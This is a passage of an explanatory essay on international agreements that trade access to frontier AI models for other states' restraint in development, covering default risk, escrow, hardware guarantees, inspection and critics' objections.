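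Justen lists ways for the United States to share models without losing its lead. It could offer models one to three generations old, models that do only one kind of task, or access that it can slow down, monitor and revoke. Each restriction protects the supplier but makes the shared model a worse substitute for a model of the recipient's own.

If the United States wanted China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, China might fear that the United States would later break the agreement and keep sole control of a powerful technology, leaving China with little to show for its restraint. Justen suggests that, if tensions were high, China might even attack American data centres to prevent this. He therefore thinks the United States might have to share power to get such an agreement, although he admits that the distinction between sharing power and making payments is blurry. A very large payment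 that the payer can't take back also gives the recipient power.

His argument is most convincing for a rival close to the frontier. A country with no realistic chance of building a frontier model might accept ordinary access in exchange for promising not to build one, but the supplier would gain little from that promise. The superpowers faced a similar problem with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Shared control of one system

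A state could keep some control over the AI system it uses instead of relying on a supplier's promise. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch and Krueger (2020) argue that competitors are under pressure to race when they can't easily share control of a single powerful system. They suggest designing AI that can take instructions representing the beliefs and values of several parties. They also imagine a trusted mediator who helps two rival teams agree on which would probably win a race. The teams could then merge, giving the likely winner slightly more influence.

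*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) works out how a jointly owned system should weigh its owners' interests when they disagree about the facts. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. An equal split gives each 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet before they see the cake.

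More generally, the system should multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner had assigned to what the system later observes. If two states start with equal weights, and one had assigned 90% to what happened and the other 10%, their weights end up in a ratio of 9 to 1. Both can agree to this in advance because each expects to be right.

Afterwards, the state with a tenth of the influence has a reason to leave and build its own system. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their result helps only if the owners still honour the contract once the bets are settled. A state that has closed its own programme can't easily leave, which makes the joint system more stable but joining riskier.

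*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a larger merger. A US-led partnership of allied governments and companies would gradually absorb other frontier developers. Chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. The number of frontier projects could fall from perhaps four to one without a formal ban. Partners would probably learn more about training models than API customers do, but anyone outside the partnership would struggle to get the chips they needed to compete.

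### A worked example

In a hypothetical agreement, a country whose best model is a year behind the frontier stops training frontier models, though it may still adapt smaller ones. In return, a leading state guarantees the country ten years of API access to the best model available.

On the day the country and the supplier sign an agreement, the country can check that the access works and compare the model with what other customers get, but it can't confirm that the model is the supplier's best. The supplier can look for large training runs in the country's data centres, but a small secret project would be much harder to find. If the supplier defaulted at this stage, the country would lose little, because its researchers and chips would still be in place.

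A few years later, the country's hospitals, banks and armed forces may depend on the model. The country's best AI researchers have probably taken other jobs, and its chips are out of date. A default would interrupt important services. Dennis and colleagues warn that if leading states go back on such commitments, recipients could end up more vulnerable and dependent than before.

How quickly the country could recover depends on whether it has kept its AI programme. Suppose that the frontier advances at a steady pace, and that a country more than a year behind can advance twice as fast as the frontier by learning from published work. If the country was a year behind when it stopped frontier training, then three years later the supplier's model is four years of progress ahead of the country's last model. Matching that model would take two years if the country has kept its programme, and three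 if it has dismantled it and needs a year to hire researchers and buy chips.

The table shows how long the country would lack a model as good as the one the supplier offered at the end of those three years. With notice, the supplier announces its withdrawal at that point but keeps providing access for another year.

| What the country kept or received | No notice | One year's notice |
|---|---|---|
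| Nothing | 36 months | 24 months |
| Researchers and chips ready to restart | 24 months | 12 months |
| Researchers and chips, plus the supplier's research after a year's delay | 12 months | None |

In the last row, the country's knowledge is never more than a year behind, so it has only a year of progress to make up, at normal speed.

These times are illustrative. They would be shorter if the country could start from another developer's open weights, and longer if the supplier also stopped selling it chips. Even in the table's best case, the country would only match an old model, and frontier models would have improved by then.

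The country's position also worsens with time because, without shared research, each further year of restraint adds six months to its recovery. Meanwhile, the supplier may become more tempted to default. Justen worries that very advanced AI could let the leading state break almost any commitment with few consequences, for example by making that state immune to a nuclear strike. Other states might refuse a deal because they expect this, even if it never happens. In Stafford and Trager's model, a promise to trade access for restraint weakens for a similar reason if the laggard learns nothing from the access.

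### Securing the supplier's promise

Several remedies could make the supplier's promise more reliable. Most of them also affect how easily the recipient could build its own model.

| Remedy | What the recipient has after a default | Does it make independent development easier? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights hosted in the recipient's country | The current model, unless the supplier can disable it | Yes, if the recipient can read and modify the weights |
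| Weights held by a third party | The current model, once the third party releases it | Only after release |
| Long notice | Time to prepare | Slightly, by making a restart cheaper |
| A halted programme kept ready | Researchers and chips | Yes, by preserving the ability to build |
| Joint ownership | Staff who know the system, and perhaps a copy | Yes for each partner, but there may be fewer programmes |
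| Votes and vetoes | A way to block or punish the supplier | Hardly |
| Inspection of large computing sites | Evidence of a breach | No, it makes secret development harder |

Hosting the weights locally gives the recipient the most immediate protection, but suppliers will worry about copying. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses devices for AI computing hardware that could verify or enforce agreed rules. These devices could let states share leading models securely, possibly at a market price. A recipient might then run a model in its own data centre without being able to copy it.

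The same hardware could contain an off switch, which would bring back the withdrawal risk. An agreement should therefore treat protection against copying separately from the power to disable the model. A permanent licence on sealed hardware would protect against copying without granting that power. Dennis and colleagues caution that much research is still needed to establish whether controls built into chips are feasible.

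A neutral third party could instead hold a copy of the weights in escrow and release it if the supplier stops providing access. The third party would need to protect the copy from theft, test that each new version deposited was the right one, and decide whether the supplier had defaulted. The recipient would also need enough chips to run the model. If it had relied entirely on the supplier's data centres, the weights might be of little use at first.

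Justen suggests that states put money or other valuable resources in escrow, which they would forfeit by breaking the agreement. If defaulting would be worth $50 billion to the supplier, and the third party has an 80% chance of ruling against it, the deposit has to exceed $62.5 billion to deter it. A deposit could work for an ordinary commercial dispute, but it would do little to restrain a state that expected to gain a decisive military advantage.

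Advance notice is easier to agree on, but a supplier willing to break its promise of access may also break its promise of notice. Cursor had a commercial contract that provided for notice, but such a contract couldn't have delayed the American order of June 2026. Notice is more useful to a recipient that also holds a local copy of the model, because the supplier can't then shorten the notice period.

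Keeping a halted programme intact may protect the recipient better than notice alone. Justen proposes that agreements proceed in small, reversible steps, and that China, for example, could initially halt its programme without dismantling it. The supplier would have to accept that the recipient could restart quickly, which is uncomfortable but gives the supplier a reason to keep its word.

Voting rights protect a state more against misuse of the shared system than against losing access to it. Critch and Krueger mention letting every member of a diverse governing committee start a shutdown. A state that used this right could stop a dangerous system but would still have no model. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a more powerful version, in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing hardware. Breaking the agreement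 would then hurt even a supplier that was far ahead, unless it had a large stock of chips without the disabling mechanism.

Inspection mainly reassures the supplier, and it may get harder over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in four years, and a recipient could hide it in a much smaller data centre. Recipients also need to inspect the supplier to know whether it is withholding a better model. Ho and colleagues note that states may fear losing secrets to inspectors, though automated monitoring could reduce that risk.

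Other states would have less to fear from giving up their own AI programmes if the leading states also stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards artificial superintelligence. Each would gather its own information on whether the other was complying. No state would fall further behind while keeping the agreement, but the United States would give up its chance to extend its lead.

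### The case against

A new government may not want to keep its predecessor's promises. A ten-year American commitment would span two or three presidential elections. If each election brought a 20% chance that the next administration would abandon the deal, the deal would have a 64% chance of surviving two elections and a 51% chance of surviving three. Justen suggests a treaty ratified by Congress, which would be harder to abandon than an informal promise. A new government in the recipient country might also restart the programme.

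Foreign aid is a discouraging precedent for promises to share AI. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. A great power would also have little to fear from breaking its word. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a scenario in which great powers stay in an agreement to limit AI mainly to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation may be enough when the stakes are modest, but probably not when a state believes it is about to win the AI race.

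The American government may be unable to deliver what it promises. Justen points out that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might continue to receive most of the benefits of advanced AI. The government would then have extra tax revenue to share, but it would need the companies' cooperation to offer access to their models.

Sharing can also spread dangerous capabilities. Dennis and colleagues worry about wider access to systems that could help people develop biological weapons, and about more developers cutting back on safety tests to compete. Because the supplier may be unable to recall a model once it is widely distributed, local weights give the recipient the best protection but are among the most dangerous things to share. Ho and colleagues suggest excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, but those may be the states whose restraint matters most.

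An offer of benefits could encourage the programmes it is meant to stop. Justen warns that states might speed up AI development to have more to bargain with. A supplier could respond by basing benefits on population or need instead of programme size, though it would then have less to offer its closest rivals.

Access may also be worth too little to justify closing a country's own AI programme. When Dennis and colleagues wrote in January 2025, most of the world could download models close to the frontier for free, and a country has no reason to close its programme for something it can get anyway. A deal becomes more attractive if suppliers stop publishing strong models, but Dennis and colleagues expect leading states to be most reluctant to share AI when it matters most to their security.

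Some critics doubt that the political conditions for such a bargain exist. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Boudreaux's argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. He thinks a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. The article also warns that a club of advanced states could deepen the divide between states that have the technology and those that don't.

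Sharing only methods for preventing loss of control avoids many of these problems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that no state benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligent system, so even one country's safety research could make every country safer. A government can share these methods without asking anyone to stop building, but for the same reason, sharing them would do little to reduce the number of independent programmes.

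### Agreements signed so far

Governments' promises to share AI do not necessarily require restraint in return. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 includes help with infrastructure and access to AI products for poorer countries. An American partnership announced in 2024 pledged $100 million for training and wider access. According to Dennis and colleagues, the sponsors of these efforts could gain diplomatic support for their own approach to AI governance. Giving that support would require much less of a country than closing its AI programme.

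It is unclear whether any agreement between governments signed in 2025 or 2026 exchanges AI access for restraint. Such an exchange could be hard to recognise, because the terms may be secret or the commitment to restraint unwritten. A government might also cut its AI programme after getting access without having promised to.

Under its contract with OpenAI, Microsoft promised not to pursue AGI in exchange for access to OpenAI's technology. When that promise ended in October 2025, Microsoft could expand its own AI programme quickly because it already had researchers, chips and models. A country that had dismantled its programme would gain much less from being released from such a promise. Finke notes that under most proposals to limit AI development, the limits would eventually end. An agreement that trades access for restraint should therefore specify what the recipient may rebuild before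 the access runs out.
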